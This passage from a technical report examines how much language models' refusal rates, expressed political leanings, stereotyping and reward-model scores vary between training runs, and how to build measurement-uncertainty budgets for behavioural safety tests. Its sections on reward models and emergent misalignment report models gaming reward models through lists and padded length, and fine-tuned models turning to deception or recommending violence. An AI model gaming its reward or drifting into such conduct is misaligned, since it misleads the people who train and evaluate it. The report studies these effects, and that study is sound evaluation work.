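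WildGuard also misses many refusals. Two annotators checked 400 responses from the 150 models. They agreed with only 53% of WildGuard's "not a refusal" labels, although it correctly labeled 98% of the responses they counted as answers. Correcting for this lowers the average harmful-compliance rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. The error in the average rate is larger than any difference between runs. Comparisons between models remain valid if WildGuard errs equally on all of them, but the annotators checked only about 16 responses per dataset, too few to establish that.

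### One model as a stand-in for its recipe

The variance figures show how far one model's score can lie from the average of its recipe. If a developer trains n pretraining runs and gives each of them m post-training seeds, the standard error of the average is

SE = √( σ_B² / n + σ_P² / (n · m) ),

where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs, here 2.7 points, and σ_P is the standard deviation between post-training seeds, here 2.1 points. The second figure includes chance in the sampled responses, which adds only 0.15 points because the test has so many prompts. The standard errors, in percentage points of the judge's rate, are:

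| Pretraining runs | One post-training seed each | Two each | Four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

A single model's average typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's average, with a 95% interval of 2.96 to 3.88. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduces this error to 1.99 points. By extrapolation, reducing it to one point would take twelve pretraining runs. With fewer than eight, no number of post-training seeds would be enough, because extra seeds reduce only the variation from post-training. These figures apply to estimates of the recipe's average and don't show how bad its worst model may be.

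If the judge errs equally on all models, its errors inflate these distances as well as the average. Correcting the average from 52.8% to 27.8% would then reduce the 3.44 points proportionally, to about 1.8.

An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the differences developers would want to detect, since the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23% of the results contradicted the ranking based on all six models per recipe. For recipes at least two points apart, 15% did.

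The same figures can be used to estimate the change a customer might notice when a developer replaces one model with another. The difference between two independent models has a standard deviation √2 times that of one model, or about 4.9 points for two full runs of the same recipe. If the models share a pretraining run and differ only in post-training, it is about 3.0 points, which is still a noticeable change in the average. The estimates don't establish that pretraining runs contribute more to variation in the average than post-training seeds do, because the interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero.

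One pretraining run took the team about 745 hours of GPU time, while one round of post-training took about 30. This gives developers a reason to train several models by repeating only the post-training, but the spread among those models would omit the variation from pretraining. If the five models in the invented example had shared a pretraining run, their standard deviation of 0.76 points would probably understate how much full runs differ.

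### Repeating a run from its own seed

Retraining a model from its recorded seed does little to preserve its refusals. To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. They confirmed that the initial weights and data order were identical, but they used different machines and did not fix the order of arithmetic operations. They then gave the new models the same safety training as the original.

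Models from the three pairs of pretraining runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore closed about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. The two repeats ran on the same kind of hardware but correlated at only 0.851, so the change of machines was not the main reason that runs with the same seed differed. In a separate short test, the weights of identical runs already differed after the first training step. By the end of the full training, the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with another seed.

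On harmless requests, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851). Models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with an earlier run showed no detectable increase in correlation on harmful requests. These repeats cover one dataset and a handful of runs, so the 18% can't be assumed to hold in general.

Post-training was much easier to repeat. The team repeated it for twelve models, using the same pretrained weights and post-training seeds and changing only how the graphics processors divided the work. The new models' weights differed from the old ones', but the corrected correlation between the old and new models' behavior was 0.9999. On seven test sets, no refusal rate changed by more than 2.3 points. A developer who wants to be able to rebuild a model should therefore save the pretrained weights, not just the pretraining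 seed.

### When the training data change too

The results so far compare models with the same safety training, and the small role of the pretraining data depends on this. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning stage with the same number from other public sources. Among models trained on the new examples, the earlier pattern held, with correlations of 0.966 for models that shared a pretraining run and 0.788 for models that did not. But when two models shared a pretraining run and only one used the new examples, the correlation was only 0.558. Changing the safety examples therefore altered which prompts defeat a model more than a new pretraining run did.

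Most of the drop came from one of the two main test sets, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the other. The first set has a companion training set, whose examples the replacement removed from the safety training. On the main dataset, the judge's average harmful-compliance rate also fell from 49% to 25%, far more than any typical difference between seeds. The result covers only one replacement set, but it suggests that a spread measured under one version of the safety data may not apply to the next.

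Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that the effects of changes in pretraining data can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. They split the pretraining of a one-billion-weight model into six branches after 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or text that describes harmful scenarios and criticizes unsafe responses. All six branches then went through identical post-training. Because the data differed between branches, the results don't measure the effect of chance alone.

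After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability, so they would have counted as equally valid in an acceptance test at that stage. The team then applied direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness, not safety. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on web pages and by 24.0 points in the branch that had ended on safety text. This gap of 8.2 points is much larger than the variation between seeds, since the standard deviations of the two drops over three seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points, respectively.

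Lu and colleagues labeled refusals by searching for set phrases, which can count a polite opening as a refusal. Labels from WildGuard matched theirs on 97% to 99% of responses and gave a similar gap. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so the team describes the branch's advantage as a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment of harm.

Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text came before a block of web text instead of after it. The gap shrank to about 0.5 points when the team added the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on four trillion. A longer pretraining run would therefore need a larger final portion of special data to show a comparable effect. Still, the experiment shows a risk in checking a tolerance before training has finished. Two checkpoints can pass the same tests and then respond differently to the same further training,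 so the results hold only for the stage tested.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues also compared three model sizes on one dataset. The difference in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. They had predicted that it would decline steadily with size, but it rose slightly before falling. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, it rose from 0.112 to 0.147. Because these trends conflict, they give no basis for predicting the difference at hundreds of billions of weights.

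There is more evidence for larger models when only fine-tuning is repeated. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have seven and eight billion weights, on a sequence of tasks with three seeds. Under plain fine-tuning, Mistral answered 75.3% of harmful test prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and Llama answered 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Across all the methods repeated, the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Chang and colleagues found a similar standard deviation, 2.1 points, between post-training seeds in much smaller models. The comparison is rough because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be from about half the estimate to six times as large.

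A customer's own fine-tuning can add variation even when its data contain nothing about safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general collections of instructions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe instructions. Every combination of model and data became substantially more harmful than the original model.

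Its size varied more between seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes, the model carried out between 73% and 82% of unsafe instructions, depending on the seed. Part of this range is probably due to chance in the answers, since it seems to come from the tests that sampled each token partly at random. With 440 prompts and one response to each, that chance could produce a range of up to about 4.6 points, on average, among five identical models. The nine-point range is also the widest among twenty combinations of model, data and training length, so it is better evidence of how misleading a single run can be than of the typical difference between seeds. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one fine-tuned Llama model could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether more random sampling makes its answers more harmful.

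Some safety training may be more stable than this. *HARC* (2026) repeated its proposed training method with three seeds and found little variation in a Llama model's resistance to four kinds of attack. But it ran each competing method with only one seed, so its results don't show whether the new method is unusually stable. All of these fine-tuning studies start from released pretrained models, so they don't measure differences between pretraining runs.

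Reinforcement learning could add further variation because the model learns from responses that it samples during training. Lu and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about refusals. They trained their web and safety branches with rewards for correct arithmetic, and both learned the task equally well. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch (standard deviation 2.8 over three seeds) and by 6.1 points in the safety branch (standard deviation 3.3). Both standard deviations are several times those after preference optimization. The difference between the branches at each seed varied by only 1.0 point, so a seed that produced a larger drop in one branch tended to produce a larger drop in the other. Comparing two recipes at matching seeds may therefore remove some of the noise.

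*Why2Speak* (2026) found larger instability in a different behavior, how far a model's actions depend on the reasoning it states. It trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. Measured dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, so even its sign changed with the seed. It was 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithful-reasoning reward. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards. This shows that one run can be too few to establish even the direction of an effect, although the study did not measure refusals.

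*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of released models, is more reassuring about relying on a single checkpoint. It found that refusal behavior varies less within a model family than between families, and concluded that one snapshot is reasonably representative of models with related post-training. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, over-refusal on one test rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. These averages can hide changes in which prompts a model answers. The audit also compared released models, not repeated runs of one recipe, so it can't separate the effect of a recipe from that of chance.

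The models of Chang and colleagues failed on a large share of prompts, so many differences between runs could cancel out in the average. When a model fails on only a few prompts, fewer differences can cancel, and the spread may be small in percentage points but large relative to the average. In the invented example, a standard deviation of 0.76 points is 38% of the mean, while 3.44 points is about 7% of the judge's 52.8%. Neither 3.44 points nor 7% of the mean is therefore a safe guess for the standard deviation of a model that answers 2% of harmful requests.

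## How much expressed values and biases vary between training runs

A refusal is fairly easy to recognize, but nobody can observe a language model's values directly. Researchers record how it answers opinion surveys, which option it picks in a dilemma, whether it completes a sentence with a stereotype, or how highly it scores other models' responses. Each method measures the model's response to one kind of prompt, so a tolerance can only limit how much those responses vary.

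There is much less evidence on variation in expressed values and biases than on variation in refusals, for which Chang and colleagues compared 150 models built on 75 pretraining runs. Recent studies of opinions and stereotypes usually fine-tune a pretrained model with three seeds. The studies that repeated pretraining used older and mostly smaller models, such as BERT. They show that expressed values can change with the seed, but they give no reliable figure for how much a current assistant's expressed values would change with a new pretraining run.

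### Answers to opinion surveys

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on opinions and measured which side they took. They used multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets. In the political sets, the share of examples with the Democratic answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The agreement score of a trained model is

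agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R),

where n_D and n_R are the numbers of questions on which its answer matches the Democratic and the Republican majority. A score of 50% means that it sides with each equally often. Training amplifies an imbalance if the score lies further from 50% than the share in the training data does, on the same side.

The team trained three models with seven or eight billion weights. All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with direct preference optimization, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. On average, every path amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered with different wording. After supervised fine-tuning alone, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% when 60% of its examples were Democratic and 26% when 40% were. Amplification was weakest when reinforcement learning followed preference optimization.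 On that path, Llama scored only 74% when 80% of its examples were Democratic.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the political experiments with two more seeds. The seed changed the order of the examples, the answers sampled during reinforcement learning, and the initial values of the adapter, a small set of added weights that the team trained while leaving the original weights fixed. The amplification pattern appeared with all three seeds, but the scores moved. The table gives their standard deviation between seeds in percentage points, pooled over the eleven training sets:

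| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Preference optimization | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Preference optimization, then reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, then preference optimization | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding preference optimization alone reduced the spread on all three models. Adding reinforcement learning alone roughly doubled it on Qwen and nearly tripled it on OLMo, but reduced it on Llama. The path in the last row has the largest spread of the five on two models and the smallest on the third. Three seeds give only rough estimates, but a developer can't assume that a spread measured on one pretrained model will hold for another. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, the difference between two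 of them has a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to the 12 points of amplification in the first Llama example.

Pooling results across training sets can hide which sets vary most. The team also reports a spread for amplification, which excludes the training sets with 0%, 50% and 100% Democratic answers. For Llama in the last row, excluding these sets lowers the spread from 5.6 points to 2.0, so most of the variation must come from them. Models trained only on one party's answers have little room to vary, so the balanced set is the likely source. If it accounts for all the variation from the three excluded sets, its standard deviation is √(11 × 5.6² − 8 × 2.0²), or about 18 points. A developer who wants a neutral model would naturally choose a balanced set, and chance may then largely decide which way the model leans.

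Two models with the same score can also differ in how firmly they hold their answers. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that were neutral after two stages of training, those that had also been neutral after the first stage switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had first leaned clearly towards one party switched on 5% to 7%. These models had different training data, so the gap isn't an effect of the seed, but a tolerance on the agreement score alone would miss it.

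If a model leans too far to one side, more training may correct it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought every Llama model back to an even score, whatever its starting score, but preference optimization on a balanced dataset left the models close to their starting scores.

### Stereotypes and other biases

Researchers first studied the effect of the pretraining seed on bias in BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) is a collection of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. One test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by occupation. It measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with gender stereotypes about occupations, averaged over five fine-tuning runs per pretrained model. Across pretraining seeds, this correlation had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard deviation would have been about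 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Further fine-tuning runs confirmed a difference of 0.203 between two of the seeds.

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) gave five BERT runs sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". Between two runs, these ratios correlated at only about 0.60, so one run's ratios predict about 36% of the variation in another's. The ratios also kept changing within a single run long after the training error had leveled off. In RoBERTa, a related model, their standard deviation over the second half of pretraining was between 21% and 95% of the mean, depending on the profession. Measured bias can therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the seed. Tang and Jiang caution that these fill-in-the-blank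 scores don't directly predict how biased a model will be in use.

Changing the fine-tuning seed can affect some biases and leave others almost unchanged. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models (7 and 11 billion weights) with three seeds each. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. But some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

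The bias patterns averaged over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the two models' publicly released versions. Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the fine-tuning data between the models and found that a model's biases depended more on its pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. This is consistent with pretraining's larger role in determining which requests a model refuses. However, the two pretrained models differed in architecture and data, so the result doesn't show how much biases would vary if only the pretraining seed changed.

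The most detailed recent evidence on stereotypes comes from *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026). Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer Korean, then tested it for stereotyping, which the training did not target. The test has 8,139 questions about social groups that give too little information for an answer, so the correct response is always "unknown". For example, a question might describe two people and ask which one committed a theft, without providing any evidence.

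The three seeds raised the share of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points compared with the original model. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and noise from repeating the test doesn't explain that gap, because testing one checkpoint twice in the same session changed its result by only 0.01 points. The recipe's average effect could still be zero or slightly negative. Only the 1.24-point increase is distinguishable from zero on its own, and if the effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the average effect extends from −0.1 to 1.7 points.

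Han separates two ways in which stereotyped answers can become more common. If A is the share of questions that the model answers at all and L is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, then S = A · L is the share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer. The change from the original model (0) to the new one (1) is exactly

ΔS = L₀ · ΔA + A₁ · ΔL.

With the first seed, the model answered 1.34 percentage points more of the questions than the original model. About 86% of the original model's answers were stereotyped, so the first term is 1.15 points and the second is only 0.09. The model gave more stereotyped answers mainly because it said "unknown" less often. This doesn't prove that its underlying preferences stayed the same, since L is measured on a different set of answered questions each time. But it shows that a bias score can change because a model answers more often.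 A tolerance for stereotyping should therefore come with one for the answer rate.

Han also trained comparison models on the same prompts with other versions of the answers. The table shows how each changed the share of questions answered, in percentage points:

| Answers used for training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
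| Original answers, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
| Short answers in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

The range in the last row is 20 times the range in the first, although the prompts and training settings were the same. With only one seed, Han could have concluded that the last set of answers makes the model more willing to guess or less willing, depending on the seed. As with safety data, a spread measured with one set of training answers may not apply to another.

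The first and third rows also show how little we can conclude from three seeds per group. All three models trained on the new style answered more questions than the original model, and all three trained on the long answers answered fewer. Even so, an exact permutation test, which compares the observed grouping with every possible one, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three separate them this completely.

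Some effects are large enough for a few seeds to establish their direction. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on situations built from concrete Chinese rules of conduct and compared them with models trained from the names of abstract values. Training on the rules raised scores on a test of moral judgment by 2.97 points for one model and 12.82 for the other, with a gain for all three seeds on each. If the rules made no difference, three gains out of three on one model would still occur one time in eight, and six out of six across both models one time in 64.

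Deployment can add variation that comparing seeds will not reveal. When Han served one checkpoint in a compressed format with lower numerical precision, stereotyped answers rose by 2.86 points, more than twice the largest of the three training effects. A second compressed format caused no detectable change. Each result comes from a single compressed copy, but together they give developers a reason to test models in the format users will receive.

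### A separate tolerance for each behavior

Across the same set of training runs, some behaviors can be stable while others vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek before answering. They repeated the same training procedure with three random seeds and tested each resulting model on 1,000 Greek questions, always taking the most probable token.

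In all three runs, the typical piece of reasoning was entirely in Greek, whereas the original model reasoned in Greek on none of the 1,000 questions. Its typical length also varied little, at 132, 148 and 152 words. But the prompts also asked for a final line in a set format, and the models left it out in 3%, 10% and 41% of cases. The third run was also the least accurate, at 68.7%, compared with 76.4% and 76.2% for the first two.

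Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the language result is partly a ceiling effect, because a share that has reached 100% can't rise further and so tends to look stable. Reasoning length has no such ceiling and is better evidence of stability. The same caution applies to safety tests. If five models all refuse every request in an easy test, the developer learns little about how much they would differ on a harder one.

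The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than any effect of data or method the team had measured until then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. These run counts are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

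A single allowance for "variation between runs" would therefore fail. A limit of ten points would be far too loose for the language of reasoning, where any visible change would be a surprise. On the missing answer line, the runs would exceed that limit almost fourfold. In the invented example, the standard deviation of 0.76 points in harmful compliance does not show how much the five models differ in political leaning or stereotyping. The developer would have to measure each of these and set its tolerance by the harm a change could cause.

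### Reward models

The values that a model learns can also depend on the seed of a different model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the second is

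P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))).

A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. If the model from one training run scores the responses 1 and 3, and the model from another scores them 11 and 13, both predict the same preference. Raw reward scores from two runs are therefore not comparable unless training fixes a common zero point.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training to fix that point, then measured how far reward models disagree. They pretrained a model five times and fine-tuned each result with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to three billion weights. The tasks were summarizing posts, giving helpful answers and keeping summaries factual. On data like those used in training, the 25 models were almost equally accurate.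 At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models diverged once they had to judge unfamiliar responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses to a prompt, other reward models scored that choice lower than the first one did, and the drop was larger if they came from a different pretraining run. When choosing among 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of posts and for helpful answers. Using larger reward models didn't close the gap. The pretraining seed also changed which part of the data each model read, so these differences aren't due to initial weights and data order alone.

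Reinforcement learning made the disagreement between reward models worse. As the language model was trained to score higher on one reward model, its responses moved away from the data on which all the reward models had agreed. A developer could therefore replace a reward model with an equally accurate one trained from another seed and get a language model that behaves differently. The description of the training recipe should include the reward model's seed, and an experiment that holds this seed fixed will miss this source of variation.

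One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistakenly high score counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues used single and averaged reward models to select summaries written by a language model, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with unselected ones. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with an average of five from different pretraining runs. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences, so it may overstate quality, but a separate language model used as a judge also favored the averages.

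Averaging five reward models didn't end reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Averaging can't remove an error that all five models share. Reinforcement learning pushes responses far from the training data, where the reward models can all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement can wrongly suggest that a score is reliable.

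### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start recommending violence in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For a developer who lets customers fine-tune models, it matters whether a harmful result would recur with a different random seed or was specific to one run.

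In the largest recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and excessive agreement with the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior often differed in which kinds had increased, so a tolerance on the overall rate would miss these differences. But each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset was trained with only one seed, so the results don't show how much of a model's pattern of misbehavior would reappear in another run.

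For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. They argue that training randomness therefore can't explain a difference between a model and its control. Matching seeds does remove differences in the order of examples, but it gives only one comparison between model and control for each combination. Another shared seed could give a larger or smaller difference, as it did for some of the training effects in Han's experiment.

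A repeated-seed experiment would have to control for noise in its tests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent advantages shrank steadily as they evaluated more responses, so much of the apparent variation between runs was noise in the test.

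Small differences in the data can also look like a real effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misbehavior, and the model then resisted further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the apparent recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

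A direct test would fine-tune one model on one of these datasets with several seeds, give every run the same large set of questions, and report each kind of misbehavior separately. Even a small laboratory could repeat a few of the 104 combinations and learn whether results differ more between combinations than between seeds.

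## Building an uncertainty budget for a behavioral test

A measured harmful-compliance rate depends on the model, the choice of prompts, chance in the answers and the judge's mistakes. Before comparing the rate with a limit, an evaluator needs to know how far it may lie from the true value. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for this, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). The core of the guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Laboratories that follow it produce an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every source of uncertainty, its size and the combined total.

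The method grew out of a questionnaire that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent to 32 national laboratories in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure for expressing measurement uncertainty, but they did not agree on one. Tests of language models are in a similar state. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found none that separated the effects of prompt wording and sampling settings on its scores.

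### From a definition to a total

A budget begins with the measurand, the exact quantity the tester intends to measure. JCGM's example is a steel bar about one meter long. For an answer to the nearest millimeter, "the length of the bar" is a sufficient definition. For an answer to the nearest micrometer, the definition must include the temperature and pressure, because at that precision the bar's length varies with both. "The model's harmful-compliance rate" is vague in the same way. Anything the definition leaves open becomes a source of uncertainty, so a usable definition specifies the checkpoint, the kind of prompts, the rule for what counts as an answer, and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.

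The tester then writes a measurement model. As *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains, testers typically can't observe the measurand directly and have to calculate it from other quantities. For a behavioral test, a simple model is

Y = R + A + P + J,

where Y is the true rate and R is the measured one. A, P and J are the corrections that would remove the errors due to chance in the answers, the choice of prompts and the judge's bias. Nobody knows these corrections exactly, so each needs a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

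JCGM allows two ways of finding a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations, for example by running the same test ten times and calculating the standard deviation of the results. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a published error rate. Suppose a tester knows only that the judge's bias lies between −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points, and has no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another. The tester can then assume a uniform distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3, or about 0.3 points, and use that figure in the budget the same way as a Type A figure.

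The combined standard uncertainty u follows from

u² = Σᵢ cᵢ² uᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ uᵢⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, and cᵢ is the change in the result when that input changes by one unit. The last term contains the covariances uᵢⱼ, which are zero if the inputs vary independently. In the model above every cᵢ is 1, so the variances of independent inputs add. For example, uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4 points combine to √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 points. Large entries dominate the total, so adding a source of 0.1 points to one of 0.7 raises the total only to 0.71.

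Covariances matter most when a tester compares two models with the same judge. If the judge overstates both models' rates by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference between them but remains in each rate.

Finally, the tester multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get an interval around the result. If the distribution is roughly normal and the uncertainty rests on enough data, a factor of 2 gives an interval with about 95% confidence, and a factor of 3 gives about 99%. JCGM cautions that levels close to 100% are hard to justify, because testers rarely know the extremes of a distribution well.

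JCGM advises testers to correct known errors rather than widen the interval to cover them. Chang and colleagues, for example, lowered their average harmful-compliance rate by 25 points to correct for refusals that the judge had missed. The budget should include the remaining uncertainty about this correction, but not the 25 points themselves. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is 9.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 2.4 points.

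### One checkpoint or the next run

Between-run variation belongs in the uncertainty budget when a test is used to predict how a model from another training run will behave. In that case, it may matter far more than measurement error. It doesn't belong in the budget when the test only measures how often one saved checkpoint shows the behavior, because that rate doesn't depend on what other runs would have produced.

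| Measurand | Is between-run variation an uncertainty? | Is the choice of prompts an uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint's rate on these exact prompts | No | No |
| This checkpoint's rate on all prompts of this kind | No | Yes |
| The recipe's average rate over many runs | Yes, but less with each run tested | Yes |
| The rate of the next model from this recipe | Yes, in full | Yes |

JCGM designed its method for quantities with an essentially unique value. A recipe has no unique harmful-compliance rate because every run produces a different one. For such cases, JCGM directs users to measure the quantities that describe the distribution, which for a recipe would be the average rate over runs and the standard deviation between runs, each with its own uncertainty.

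Much of the machine learning literature treats differences between runs as uncertainty, which is correct for its purposes. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of uncertainty for classifiers such as those that map land cover from satellite images. One source is the fitted parameters, partly because training can end at different solutions. The measurand is a property of the land, so if one run labels a field as forest and another labels it as pasture, at least one is wrong. A behavioral test measures the model itself, so a tester can measure two runs correctly and still get two different rates.

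The distinction between the first two rows of the table comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind. Among the 22 leading models compared, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety test almost always concerns the wider population of prompts, because users won't limit themselves to the developer's.

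A definition must also state how many attempts count, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. *The Instability of Safety* examined 454 cases in which a model had fully answered a harmful prompt at least once in 20 responses. In the median case, a person would need two attempts on average to get an answer. Suppose a checkpoint answers 2% of harmful requests when it responds once to each. If the same 2% of requests always succeed, five attempts per request still yield answers to 2%. If every request has a 2% chance on each attempt, 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, succeed within five attempts. A limit on the single-attempt rate would therefore protect users to very different degrees in the two cases.

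### Chance in the answers

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), part of the standard known as ISO 5725, supplies terms for what happens when a tester repeats a test. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same operator applies the same method to identical items with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when different laboratories apply the method to identical items with their own operators and equipment. The standard's basic model for one result is

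y = m + B + e,

where m is the general average, B is the laboratory's own deviation from it, and e is random error within the laboratory. The variance of e measures repeatability, and the variances of B and e together measure reproducibility.

For a language model, the "laboratory" is the test setup, including the judge, software and hardware. Both terms apply only when every laboratory tests the identical item. A checkpoint meets this condition because its weights can be copied exactly, but a second training run produces a different item, so its deviation belongs in neither B nor e. ISO's reproducibility also differs from the bit-for-bit repetition of training that Donaghy and colleagues achieved.

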